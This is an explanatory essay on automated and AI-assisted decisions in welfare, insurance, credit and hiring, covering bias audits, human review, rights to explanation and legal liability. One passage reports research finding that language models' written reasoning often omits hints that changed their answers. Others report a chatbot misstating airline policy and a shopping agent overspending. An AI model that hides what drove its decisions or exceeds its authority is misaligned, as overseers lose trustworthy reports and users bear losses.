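Non-Dutch applicants were more likely to face a needless investigation, but the model's flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants. An imperfect model generally can't be equally fair on all such measures if one group has a higher share of faulty applications. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in this data deserved investigation, against 47% of the Dutch ones, though these percentages depend on investigators' judgements, which could be biased.

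The city chose to equalise the measure in the middle row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It retrained the model, giving faulty applications less weight if they came from people with non-Western nationalities and more weight if they came from people with Western nationalities. It did the opposite for sound applications. In tests, most of the difference disappeared.

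When the city used Smart Check on real applications between June and August 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city had built it to reduce the number of investigations, but it increased them and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding faulty applications. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the city set the threshold for flagging too low. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of applicants. A higher threshold might have prevented the increase in investigations, but the change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain. It may partly have been chance, since the pilot covered only about 1,600 applications.

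Amsterdam stopped its welfare AI project in November 2023. It had spent roughly €535,000, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Caseworkers went back to screening applications, using a process that the city's analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, thinks the city avoided that problem instead of solving it.

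A council of benefit recipients and advocates had objected for a different reason. It wrote that scoring everybody was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The arithmetic supports this objection. Among 1,600 applications, 3% is 48 frauds. A model that caught all of them and wrongly flagged just 5% of the other applicants would still flag about 78 honest people. Smart Check was meant to detect errors as well as fraud, which makes it easier to defend, but a home visit from an investigator may feel the same to the applicant in either case.

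### Checks in use in 2026

In 2025 the UK tax authority, HMRC, began using flight data to find families who might have left the country while still receiving child benefit. It expected to save about £350 million over five years. At first it suspended payments without warning, including payments to people who had only taken short holidays, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed 'cavalier' over Child Benefit fraud crackdown*. By January 2026 HMRC had restored payments in more than 70% of the initial cases and changed its approach, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit*.

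HMRC repeated Robodebt's mistake, but it suspended payments rather than raising debts. A flight record can show that a family left, but a missing record of their return doesn't prove that they stayed away. HMRC could have asked families before it stopped paying them, though it would have paid a few more weeks' benefit to those who really had emigrated.

The Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to flag suspicious requests for advances, which are early payments to people who have just claimed Universal Credit. An internal analysis from February 2024, obtained by the campaign group Public Law Project, found statistically significant differences in how the model treated people by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department replied that a person always makes the final decision. This review may prevent a wrongful refusal, but someone wrongly flagged can still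 have to wait for money she needs immediately.

A 2025 US law requires states to check whether many adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, are working or doing an approved activity for 80 hours a month. Most states have to begin by January 2027. A person can also qualify by earning at least $580 a month, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage. Where possible, states must use data they already have before asking people for documents.

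Wage records could create the same problem as Australia's tax data, because employers generally report to states by quarter. Someone who earned nothing in July or August and $900 in September meets the income test for September, but dividing her quarterly total by three gives $300 a month, so she appears to fail. The law allows six-month averaging for seasonal workers, but this gives them another way to qualify and does not create a debt.

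Arkansas tried a similar requirement in 2018, and about 18,000 people lost coverage within months. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues (2019) found that more than 95% of the people it targeted appeared to meet the requirement or qualify for an exemption, and that many were confused about how to report. Good data matching would have saved some of them from having to report, but it can't help a person whose work appears in no database, such as someone who cares for a neighbour, unless the state accepts other evidence.

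### Using AI to find people to pay

Agencies can also use data to find people who are missing out on benefits. UK claimants went without about £3.7 billion in 2024–25 because they had not told the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) about a change in their circumstances, such as a worsening disability, according to Credit Connect's *DWP faces scrutiny over bank account check powers*.

During the pandemic, Togo's government automated decisions about who would receive money from Novissi, an emergency scheme that sent cash to people's mobile phones. Togo had no register of household incomes, so Emily Aiken and colleagues (2022) helped the government identify the poorest districts from satellite images and other data, and then the poorest people in those districts from their patterns of phone use. They trained their model on surveys of how much people consumed and compared it with other methods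 the government could have used.

In Togo, machine learning using phone records left out 4% to 21% fewer of the people who should have received aid than the geographical methods the government was considering. It would have left out 9% to 35% more than a full national register, which Togo did not have and could not have built in time. The model therefore improved on the real alternatives, but an applicant could hardly have checked why her phone calls made her seem too well off, and people without phones needed another way to apply.

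Mistakes in Novissi cost poor people money they badly needed, but did not leave them with debts or accusations of fraud. A moderately accurate model is therefore much easier to justify there than in a system that automatically demands money back.

### From caseworkers to system designers

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers shifted discretion within Dutch agencies. Officials once met claimants and decided their cases, with considerable freedom in practice. Later, officials entered details on a screen and software guided the decision. In some agencies, including the one that paid student grants, the software eventually handled ordinary cases from start to finish. System analysts and programmers then held much of the remaining discretion because they had to turn the law into exact instructions.

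A statute may tell an agency to count a person's income, but a designer has to choose which database to use, how long the person has to reply, and what happens if they don't. Robodebt's designers exceeded this discretion by adopting income averaging, which the law did not permit.

Agencies leave some of these choices to private companies. In Michigan, four people accused of fraud sued the contractors that had designed and sold MiDAS, and settled for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. A claimant who knows only the agency's name may not realise that a contractor wrote the rule used to accuse her.

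Bovens and Zouridis thought computers had almost perfected the routine application of the law, but worried about difficult cases and about who would supervise the designers. The successor to the student-grant agency in their example used a simple risk profile to choose which students to check for fraud, based on age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. The agency selected students with a migration background far more often than others, although the profile did not include nationality or ethnicity. The government apologised in 2024.

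Caseworkers are not necessarily fairer, as Amsterdam found when it measured how fair its own were. But a caseworker who sees Anna's payslips can recognise that an average makes no sense for her, and can tell a manager if the same thing keeps happening. The Royal Commission recommended that the Australian benefits agency consult such staff when it designs new programmes. It also called for agencies to publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions so that independent experts can examine them. It asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit them.

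Publishing Robodebt's formula would have been enough to expose it, because any lawyer who read "divide by 26" could have compared it with the statute. Amsterdam published the 15 characteristics Smart Check used before the pilot, but nobody could tell from the list that the model would wrongly flag more women than men.

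## Can human review or a right to an explanation replace the missing monitoring?

The Department for Work and Pensions responded to evidence of bias in its fraud model by saying that a person always makes the final decision. Lawmakers in many countries also rely on human review, in which a person checks an AI output before or after it takes effect, and many have given people a right to an explanation. Human review relies on the reviewer being able to judge the decision, while a right to an explanation relies on the exposed party being able to judge it herself once she knows the reasons.

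Human review or a right to an explanation might have worked against Robodebt, because an official or Anna herself could have checked the arithmetic against her payslips. Both are less effective against a wrong prediction of how long a patient will take to recover, or a bias that appears only across thousands of cases.

### Reviewers who agree with the machine

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, and some require that staff be free to override it. Others call for "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that the reviewer understands the system and weighs other evidence. Green argues that research gives little reason to think people can do this. He also thinks the policies do harm, because an agency that can point to a reviewer can more easily adopt a faulty tool and escape blame when it fails.

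The usual worry about human review is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested this in the Netherlands by giving 605 people a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other information. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In a second experiment, with 904 people, participants followed the advice more often when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. The pattern did not appear in a third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, but that experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits affair, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

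*‘Just like I thought’* tested a mock crime-prediction system with Dutch police officers. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. The officers did not follow the system blindly, so they might have caught some of its errors. But a reviewer like this is least useful when she shares the system's bias, which is likely if the system learned from her colleagues' past decisions.

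Experiments with newer systems also show people accepting bad advice. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave doctors written cases with recommendations from a language model. Doctors who received only correct recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnosis, compared with 73.3% for those who received errors in half the cases. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, so training did not prevent the problem. In experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026), 1,372 people could consult a chatbot while answering trick questions. Their accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Paying them for correct answers did not eliminate the pattern. These people were looking for help, not checking someone else's decision, and a professional reviewer might be more suspicious.

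In a setting closer to real oversight, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025) asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They followed the advice as readily when the system was designed to discriminate as when it was fair. This isn't surprising, since they saw applicants individually and couldn't compare how the system treated whole groups.

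### A day with 400 cases

Reviewers also need time. Green says overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule, according to Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). A reviewer who had to check 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. That is much longer than the 1.2 seconds Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each PxDx rejection, but it is too short to read a month of therapy notes.

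Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of cases, or 20 of the 400. Working at this speed, the reviewer notices and corrects 30% of the errors, or 6. She also overturns 2% of the 380 correct recommendations, which creates about 8 new errors. That leaves 14 of the system's errors and about 8 of her own, for a total of about 22, compared with 20 if she had not reviewed the cases.

In general, review reduces the number of errors only if

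eh > (1 − e)f

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, h the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct ones that she overturns. If the system is wrong 20% of the time, she must be more than 4 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a correct one. If it is wrong 5% of the time, she must be more than 19 times as likely. Reviewers therefore find it harder to improve on a system as it gets better, and they also have less reason to stay alert.

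The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad. If the reviewer sees only refusals and can only turn them into approvals, her mistakes cost the insurer money but don't leave anyone without care. Such a review may be worth having even if it increases the total number of errors.

Giving reviewers more time would help, but it costs money. If a proper check takes six minutes, one reviewer can check 80 cases a day, and 80 cases chosen at random would contain about 4 of the 20 errors. Checking all 400 in a day would take five reviewers, which might cancel out the savings from automation.

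### When review does improve decisions

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Reviewers therefore seem most useful where they have relevant information that the system lacks.

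Staff who screen reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had such knowledge because they had the details of each report. A technical fault caused their risk tool to display some wrong scores, and Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. A caseworker can phone a claimant and learn that her employer has closed, but a reviewer who receives only the system's summary lacks such knowledge.

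The order of work can also matter. Green discusses having reviewers make their own decision before they see the AI's advice, which is one of the better-supported ideas. This makes it harder to agree out of habit, but it takes as long as deciding the case without AI. The MASAI breast screening trial used a less time-consuming arrangement, in which the software's score determined which mammograms needed a second radiologist. It worked because the score was good at identifying high-risk mammograms. If a system gives wrong answers with high confidence for a whole group of claimants, a process that reviews only doubtful cases will miss those errors.

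Reviewers must also be free to disagree with the AI. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct every error they flagged. An office can unintentionally create the same pressure to agree, for example by requiring a written justification only when staff depart from the recommendation. The alleged 1% target in the Lokken case would have created much stronger pressure.

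An employer can test whether its review works by planting errors. Airport X-ray machines sometimes insert an image of a weapon into the scan of a harmless bag to test whether the screener notices. An insurer could mix cases with known answers into a reviewer's queue and measure h and f directly. If an agency reports only how often its staff agree with the system, it can't tell whether a high rate means that the system is usually right or that the staff have stopped reading the cases.

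### Three kinds of explanation

An explanation can describe how a system works in general, why it made a particular decision, or what would have changed the result. Suppose a phone company accepts customers who score at least 45 points. Everyone starts with 50. The score rises by 4 for each year at their current address, falls by 12 for each missed payment, and falls by 8 if they live in a postcode where many people default.

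That description is the general explanation. For an applicant with two years at her address, one missed payment and a bad postcode, the explanation of her case is

50 + 8 − 12 − 8 = 38.

She would have passed without the missed payment (50 points), with a different postcode (46) or after two more years at her address (46). Philosophers and lawyers call these counterfactual explanations. All three are true, so a company that has to give only one can choose the most convenient. It would probably mention the missed payment, which sounds like her own fault, and leave out the postcode.

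If the missed payment belongs to someone else with a similar name, this information lets the applicant prove the mistake. But she cannot tell from it whether a missed payment deserves a 12-point penalty, or whether the postcode is a stand-in for ethnicity. To judge that, she would need the payment records of thousands of other customers. A complex model is harder still to judge, because the effect of one fact may depend on dozens of others.

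### What the European court requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains both remedies. Article 22 gives people a right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Where an organisation relies on consent or a contract, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to meaningful information about the logic involved.

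The word "solely" leaves a gap. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores and sends them to banks, so it could argue that the banks make the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case, after a bank refused a loan to someone with a low SCHUFA score. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court reasoned that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" and that people would lose their protection if the law covered only the bank's final step.

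An institution therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee sign off on a decision that a program has in effect made. The court did not say how strong the reliance must be, and the answer may depend on evidence that only the institution has, such as how often its staff depart from the score.

In the case behind the second ruling, a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment had found that she could not afford the contract. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not told her enough, but the authority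 responsible for enforcing that ruling decided that it had.

The CJEU held in February 2025 that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand either. A company might satisfy the rule with a counterfactual explanation, which shows how far different personal data would have changed the result.

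Dun & Bradstreet had argued that the details were a trade secret. A company that makes this claim must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which will weigh the interests on each side, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The EU's top court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret.

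This is a sensible answer to secrecy, since a judge can compare the explanation with the actual calculation without making the calculation public. But the judge will need an expert's help, and the expert will need more than the formula. The Austrian court's expert also wanted CK's value for every factor and a list of scores produced by the same rule during the six months before and after hers. Without other people's scores, even someone who had the formula could not confirm that the company had used it. CK pursued her case for more than five years over a €10 contract, which few people would do.

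### Does a written reason report the real one?

The explanation for a decision made by the points system is the calculation that produced it. A language model writes an explanation in much the same way as it writes anything else, so its explanation may be clear and plausible but leave out what influenced the decision.

Researchers at Anthropic (2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by slipping hints into exam questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, objected that the hints were so simple that the models could use them without writing anything down. In its own tests (2025), models nearly always revealed a hint when they had to work something out to use it. Reasoning traces may therefore be more reliable for a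 long calculation than for a quick prejudice. All these models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about the ones in use today.

A claimant seldom sees the reasoning. She gets a short letter, which may omit a motive that appears in the reasoning trace, as happened with the executive's bonus in one of So and Imas's trials.

The reasons people give for their decisions are not necessarily better than a program's. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose among identical stockings. Shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right and then explained their choice by its quality. With a program, an investigator can at least test the stated reason directly by changing the fact it cites, such as a patient's ability to feed himself, and running the case again. The patient can't do this because he has no access to the system.

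### The rules in October 2026

| Rule | When it applies | What it provides | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Software alone makes a significant decision, including a score that others draw strongly on | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest, subject to exceptions | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | An AI system counts as high-risk | A design that lets people oversee the system and override it | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring and public benefits |
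| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer bases a significant, harmful decision on a listed high-risk system | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Tied to the high-risk list |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest | In force since February 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Software materially influences a consequential decision | Notice, record-keeping and human review | From 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |

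Under the GDPR, human review can remove the right to an explanation. If a person plays a real part in the decision, Article 22 no longer applies, and neither does the right under Article 15 to an explanation of automated decisions. A claimant could therefore lose her right to the reasons in exchange for a hurried review. Article 86 of the AI Act would close much of this gap, because it covers decisions that people make using an AI system's output.

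The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes eligibility for public benefits, credit scoring, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It does not include a private insurer's decisions on claims, or ordinary advice from a financial adviser or lawyer. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk uses in July 2026. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, is separate from those duties but depends on the same high-risk classification, so it is unclear how far people can rely on it before December 2027.

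Under Article 14, overseers should also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Given how the AI-trained doctors performed, awareness is unlikely to be enough. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act does not specify how long a review should take.

The UK used to prohibit software from making significant decisions alone, with exceptions like those in the GDPR. The 2025 Act now generally allows such decisions if the organisation provides the safeguards in the table, but it keeps stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved, so a clerk's approval should not count if the clerk approves everything.

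Colorado's earlier AI law never took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with SB 26-189, which covers software that "materially influences" decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). That is a lower threshold than "solely", so a human signature would not exempt a decision. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) describes the new approach as one of transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review. The law has special provisions for insurers, creditors and organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, according to Holland & Knight (2026), so patients and policyholders may not have the same rights as other consumers. xAI has challenged the law in court, which could delay it.

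Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but the old duty would have required companies to look for patterns across many decisions, while notice and review mostly help people one case at a time.

### Auditors who see many cases at once

An auditor can look for such patterns. Suppose she draws 400 refusals at random, as many as the hurried reviewer checks in a day, and spends an hour on each. If she finds 52 wrong, she can estimate an error rate of 13%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 16%. The work takes 50 working days, but the estimate applies to all of the system's refusals.

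The auditor needs records of each case as it stood at the time, including the data the system received, the version and threshold in use, the recommendation, how long a reviewer spent on it, whether the reviewer changed it, and the final decision. The auditor also needs approved cases for comparison, and later outcomes where they show who was right. Testing for discrimination requires information such as age or ethnicity, which many organisations avoid collecting. Finding a conflict of interest requires contracts, staff targets and internal analyses like the ones that exposed Schwab.

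Organisations have to keep these records long enough for people to use them in challenging a decision. The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. The Lokken family sued 16 months after the insurer stopped paying, and a company that deleted its logs after six months would no longer have had the ones from when payment stopped.

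Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not adopt the system without democratic approval. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, which has the information. It would also delay useful systems. Amsterdam's experience suggests that a careful plan can pass outside review and still fail in use, so agencies would need to keep testing after adoption.

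If an auditor finds that a rule is wrong, someone still has to reopen every decision that relied on it. The Australian department failed to do this when claimants won their Robodebt appeals.

The exposed party also has to trust the auditor, whose work is another credence good. A law California passed in September 2026 requires the state to open a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct covered audits. They must keep the evidence for their findings for at least 10 years. Their reports must describe any important gaps in the information or access they had, which should make it harder for a company to withhold records and still advertise a clean audit.

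Registered auditors may not have financial or other interests that would impair their independence, or evaluate systems they helped to build. A person who had a major role in the work under audit may not join the audit team within 12 months. The company may still pay for its own audit. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final version only bars individuals from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired soon afterwards has a reason to be lenient.

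The registry's scope is narrow too. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. It will show whether an insurer wrongly refuses care only if a state law requires controls against that. The company receives the report, and the law does not require anyone to publish it or give it to patients.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a companion bill, SB 813, on the same day, according to CIO Dive. It covers how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law. An analysis for the California Assembly, written before the bill passed, describes a commission that would set minimum standards for legal compliance and stricter ones for safety. Those standards will determine whether auditors examine a sample of actual decisions or only the company's written procedures.

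## Who answers when an AI-assisted decision does harm?

An auditor who finds a wrong decision usually can't make anyone correct it or pay for the harm. Nobody may end up answering for it, for any of three reasons. First, nobody may be to blame, as when a well-tested program misses a tumour that most radiologists would also have missed. Second, someone may be to blame, but the patient can't find out who, because a hospital, a software vendor and a model's developer each made some of the choices. Third, the patient may know who was at fault but be unable to make that party pay, because it has legal immunity or no money.

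These gaps need different remedies. A patient whose hospital has immunity gains nothing from a philosophical argument that the hospital is to blame. Compensation doesn't always require blame, since the law can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product even if it took every reasonable precaution.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody is morally responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do, a problem he called the responsibility gap. A person is normally responsible for a machine's behaviour only if she has some control over it and can foresee what it will do. The programmer of an ordinary machine meets this condition because she wrote its rules. A learning machine changes its rules with experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict its behaviour. Matthias thought society must either give up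 such machines or accept the gap.

Johannes Himmelreich replied in 2019 that a commander can be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, much as she can for what soldiers do when they use their own judgement. Peter Königs (2022) challenged defenders of a responsibility gap to explain when it arises and why it would be bad. People who knowingly take a risk usually remain responsible for the result. A hospital that uses a program it knows will sometimes be wrong has chosen to expose its patients to that risk, even if nobody can list the errors in advance.

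This seems right for most of the cases so far. Officials could predict exactly what Robodebt's averaging would do. But suppose a hospital tested a program carefully and adopted it because it missed fewer cancers than the doctors. The hospital is responsible for that decision, but the decision was good, and it would be odd to blame the hospital for the one tumour the program missed. So there can be harms for which no one is to blame. The same is true of a drug's rare side effects, and patients can still receive compensation.

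Finding the person responsible is often harder. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult to hold any of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in 1996, adding that people treat bugs as inevitable and blame the computer, while software companies claim ownership of their programs but deny liability for them.

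Blame can also fall on someone who is easy to find but had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. A reviewer with 72 seconds for each case would be in this position if her employer blamed her for every error she missed.

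### One wrong dose and five defendants

Suppose Nora sees a doctor at a private US clinic about an irregular heartbeat. The doctor uses a prescribing tool to find the right dose of a blood thinner. The tool's vendor built it on a large developer's language model. The tool recommends the full dose, although a blood test in Nora's record shows that her kidneys clear the drug slowly. The doctor accepts the recommendation, and three weeks later Nora has a serious bleed.

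| Defendant | Legal route | What Nora must prove | Usual obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Negligence | A competent doctor would have checked her kidneys, and a lower dose would probably have prevented the bleed | Experts may disagree about how far doctors can rely on such a tool |
| Clinic, as deployer | Liability for its employee's negligence, or for its own | The doctor was careless at work, or the clinic chose or tested the tool carelessly | The doctor may be an independent contractor, and the clinic holds the test records |
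| Vendor | Product liability or negligence | The tool was defective or carelessly made, and this caused the bleed | The doctor made the final choice; trade secrets; federal pre-emption for some devices |
| Developer | Product liability or negligence | The model itself was at fault, not just the vendor's use of it | The vendor changed the model, or the developer's terms forbade medical use |
| Public body, if it ran the clinic | Negligence, where a statute lifts its immunity | Largely the same as for the clinic | Immunity for policy decisions, and short deadlines |

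Nora's best claim is probably against the doctor, because the blood test was in the record. But if most competent doctors come to rely on such tools, accepting the recommendation may meet the standard of care, and rejecting good advice may start to look careless.

A claim that the clinic failed to test the tool is harder. In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand suggested that a party is careless if it omits a precaution when

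B < PL

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose the clinic belongs to a chain that uses the tool for 10,000 prescriptions a year. The tool gets 10 of them dangerously wrong and doctors catch 8, leaving 2 injuries that cost $200,000 each. Testing the tool on 500 randomly chosen past prescriptions would cost $20,000. The chance that the test includes at least one dangerous error is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. If finding one error led the chain to fix the fault, the test would save an expected $157,000 in the first year, so it was careless to omit it.

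Nora could still lose, because she normally has to show that the test would more likely than not have revealed the fault, and its chance of doing so was only 39%. She would do better to argue that the chain should have tested patients with weak kidneys separately. If these patients make up a tenth of all patients and account for all the errors, testing 500 of their prescriptions would reveal the fault more than 99% of the time.

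The vendor may say its test results are trade secrets. A court can order the vendor to show them to Nora's experts in confidence, but this takes time and money. Pre-emption, under which federal law overrides state law, is a smaller obstacle here than it was in the Lokken case. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the US Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over medical devices that had passed the strictest federal approval process. The makers of most AI devices took an easier route, by showing that their device was similar to an existing one, and claims over those devices usually survive.

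Contracts affect who finally pays. Vendors often use them to limit what they owe a customer to a year's fees and to require a professional to check every output. Nora did not sign such a contract, so it does not limit her claim against the vendor. But if she wins $400,000 from a clinic that pays $30,000 a year for the tool, the clinic may recover only $30,000 from the vendor.

A claim against the developer would be more speculative. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

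If a federal veterans' hospital had treated Nora, she would sue the US government instead of the doctor. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims over a careless prescription but not over decisions that involve policy judgement, and the government might argue that choosing the tool was such a decision. Benefit claimants can face stricter limits. In the litigation over Michigan's automatic fraud findings, the state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that claimants had to give notice within six months of losing their money, which excluded many people. In 2022 it decided that claimants could seek damages for a breach of their constitutional rights.

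An investor who lost savings through the same kind of error would also have fewer options than Nora, because US product liability generally does not cover purely financial losses. The investor would have to rely on claims of negligence, breach of contract or, if the adviser was a fiduciary, breach of fiduciary duty.

### A chatbot's promise and an agent's purchase

The person harmed has a simpler claim when a company's chatbot misstates its own rules. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a flight Jake Moffatt booked after his grandmother died. The chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket, but the airline did not allow this.

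Air Canada denied liability for what its chatbot had told a customer, Moffatt. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. He called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website (Daly and Low, 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*). The correct rule appeared elsewhere on the site, but Rivers held that customers did not have to check one page against another, according to Business Law Today. He awarded Moffatt about C$650 because the airline had failed to take reasonable care.

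The decision does not bind any court, and Moffatt's case was unusually easy to prove. He had a screenshot of the conversation, and Air Canada's staff told him the real rule. He did not need to explain why the chatbot had made the mistake. Someone whose chatbot recommended an unsuitable pension fund would have to show that the advice was bad, the usual difficulty with a credence good.

An AI agent can cause a loss by exceeding its authority. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including fees. They explain that a human agent who is authorized to spend $100 but spends $150 may have to pay the $50 difference. A program can't pay, so the loss falls on the user, the seller or the AI's provider. Nearly all US states have adopted a uniform law that lets software form a contract without a person's review. The user may therefore have to pay the seller for the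 eggs and try to recover the money from the provider, whose terms probably limit its liability.

### Can a software vendor be an employer's agent?

Derek Mobley sued Workday, a software vendor, instead of the companies that used its recruitment platform. He is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, and he says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and got none of them. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. US employment law prohibits discrimination by employers and by "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argues that Workday is such an agent.

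In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin let the plaintiff proceed on a delegation theory. If his account is true, employers had delegated their traditional task of rejecting or advancing candidates to Workday, and it did not matter that software carried it out. Lin contrasted this with an employer using a spreadsheet, whose maker takes no part in the decision, to filter out everyone over 40.

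Lin also described a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination because they would not know about the design. Unless the vendor could be held liable as their agent, nobody would be liable, even though the vendor was clearly to blame.

Lin's ruling, like the 2025 ruling in the Lokken case, took the allegations as true, so it did not establish that Workday is an agent or that its tools discriminate. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, which allege that the tools disadvantage a group whether or not anyone intends it. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. According to *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026), in June 2026 she refused to dismiss most of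 the amended claims, including one alleging that the software disadvantages disabled people by treating employment gaps as a warning sign.

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that Workday asked Lin on 10 November 2026 to break up the group. Workday also opposes a class action that could cover millions of applicants. It argues that customers configure its software differently and make their own decisions, and that nobody has shown that its tools assessed most of the applications. Lin plans to hear arguments in March about the class action. Workday has also argued that federal age discrimination law does not allow job applicants to bring disparate impact claims. Two federal appeals courts agree, according to HR Dive.

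If Workday succeeds in breaking up the group of applicants, they could still sue individually. Each would then need to find out which features an employer had switched on and whether those features affected the result. The applicants say the cost and complexity make this unrealistic (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). Some never discover that AI was involved. According to Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy (2026), in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI*, two recent hiring cases show that an employer can win without a court deciding whether it used AI.

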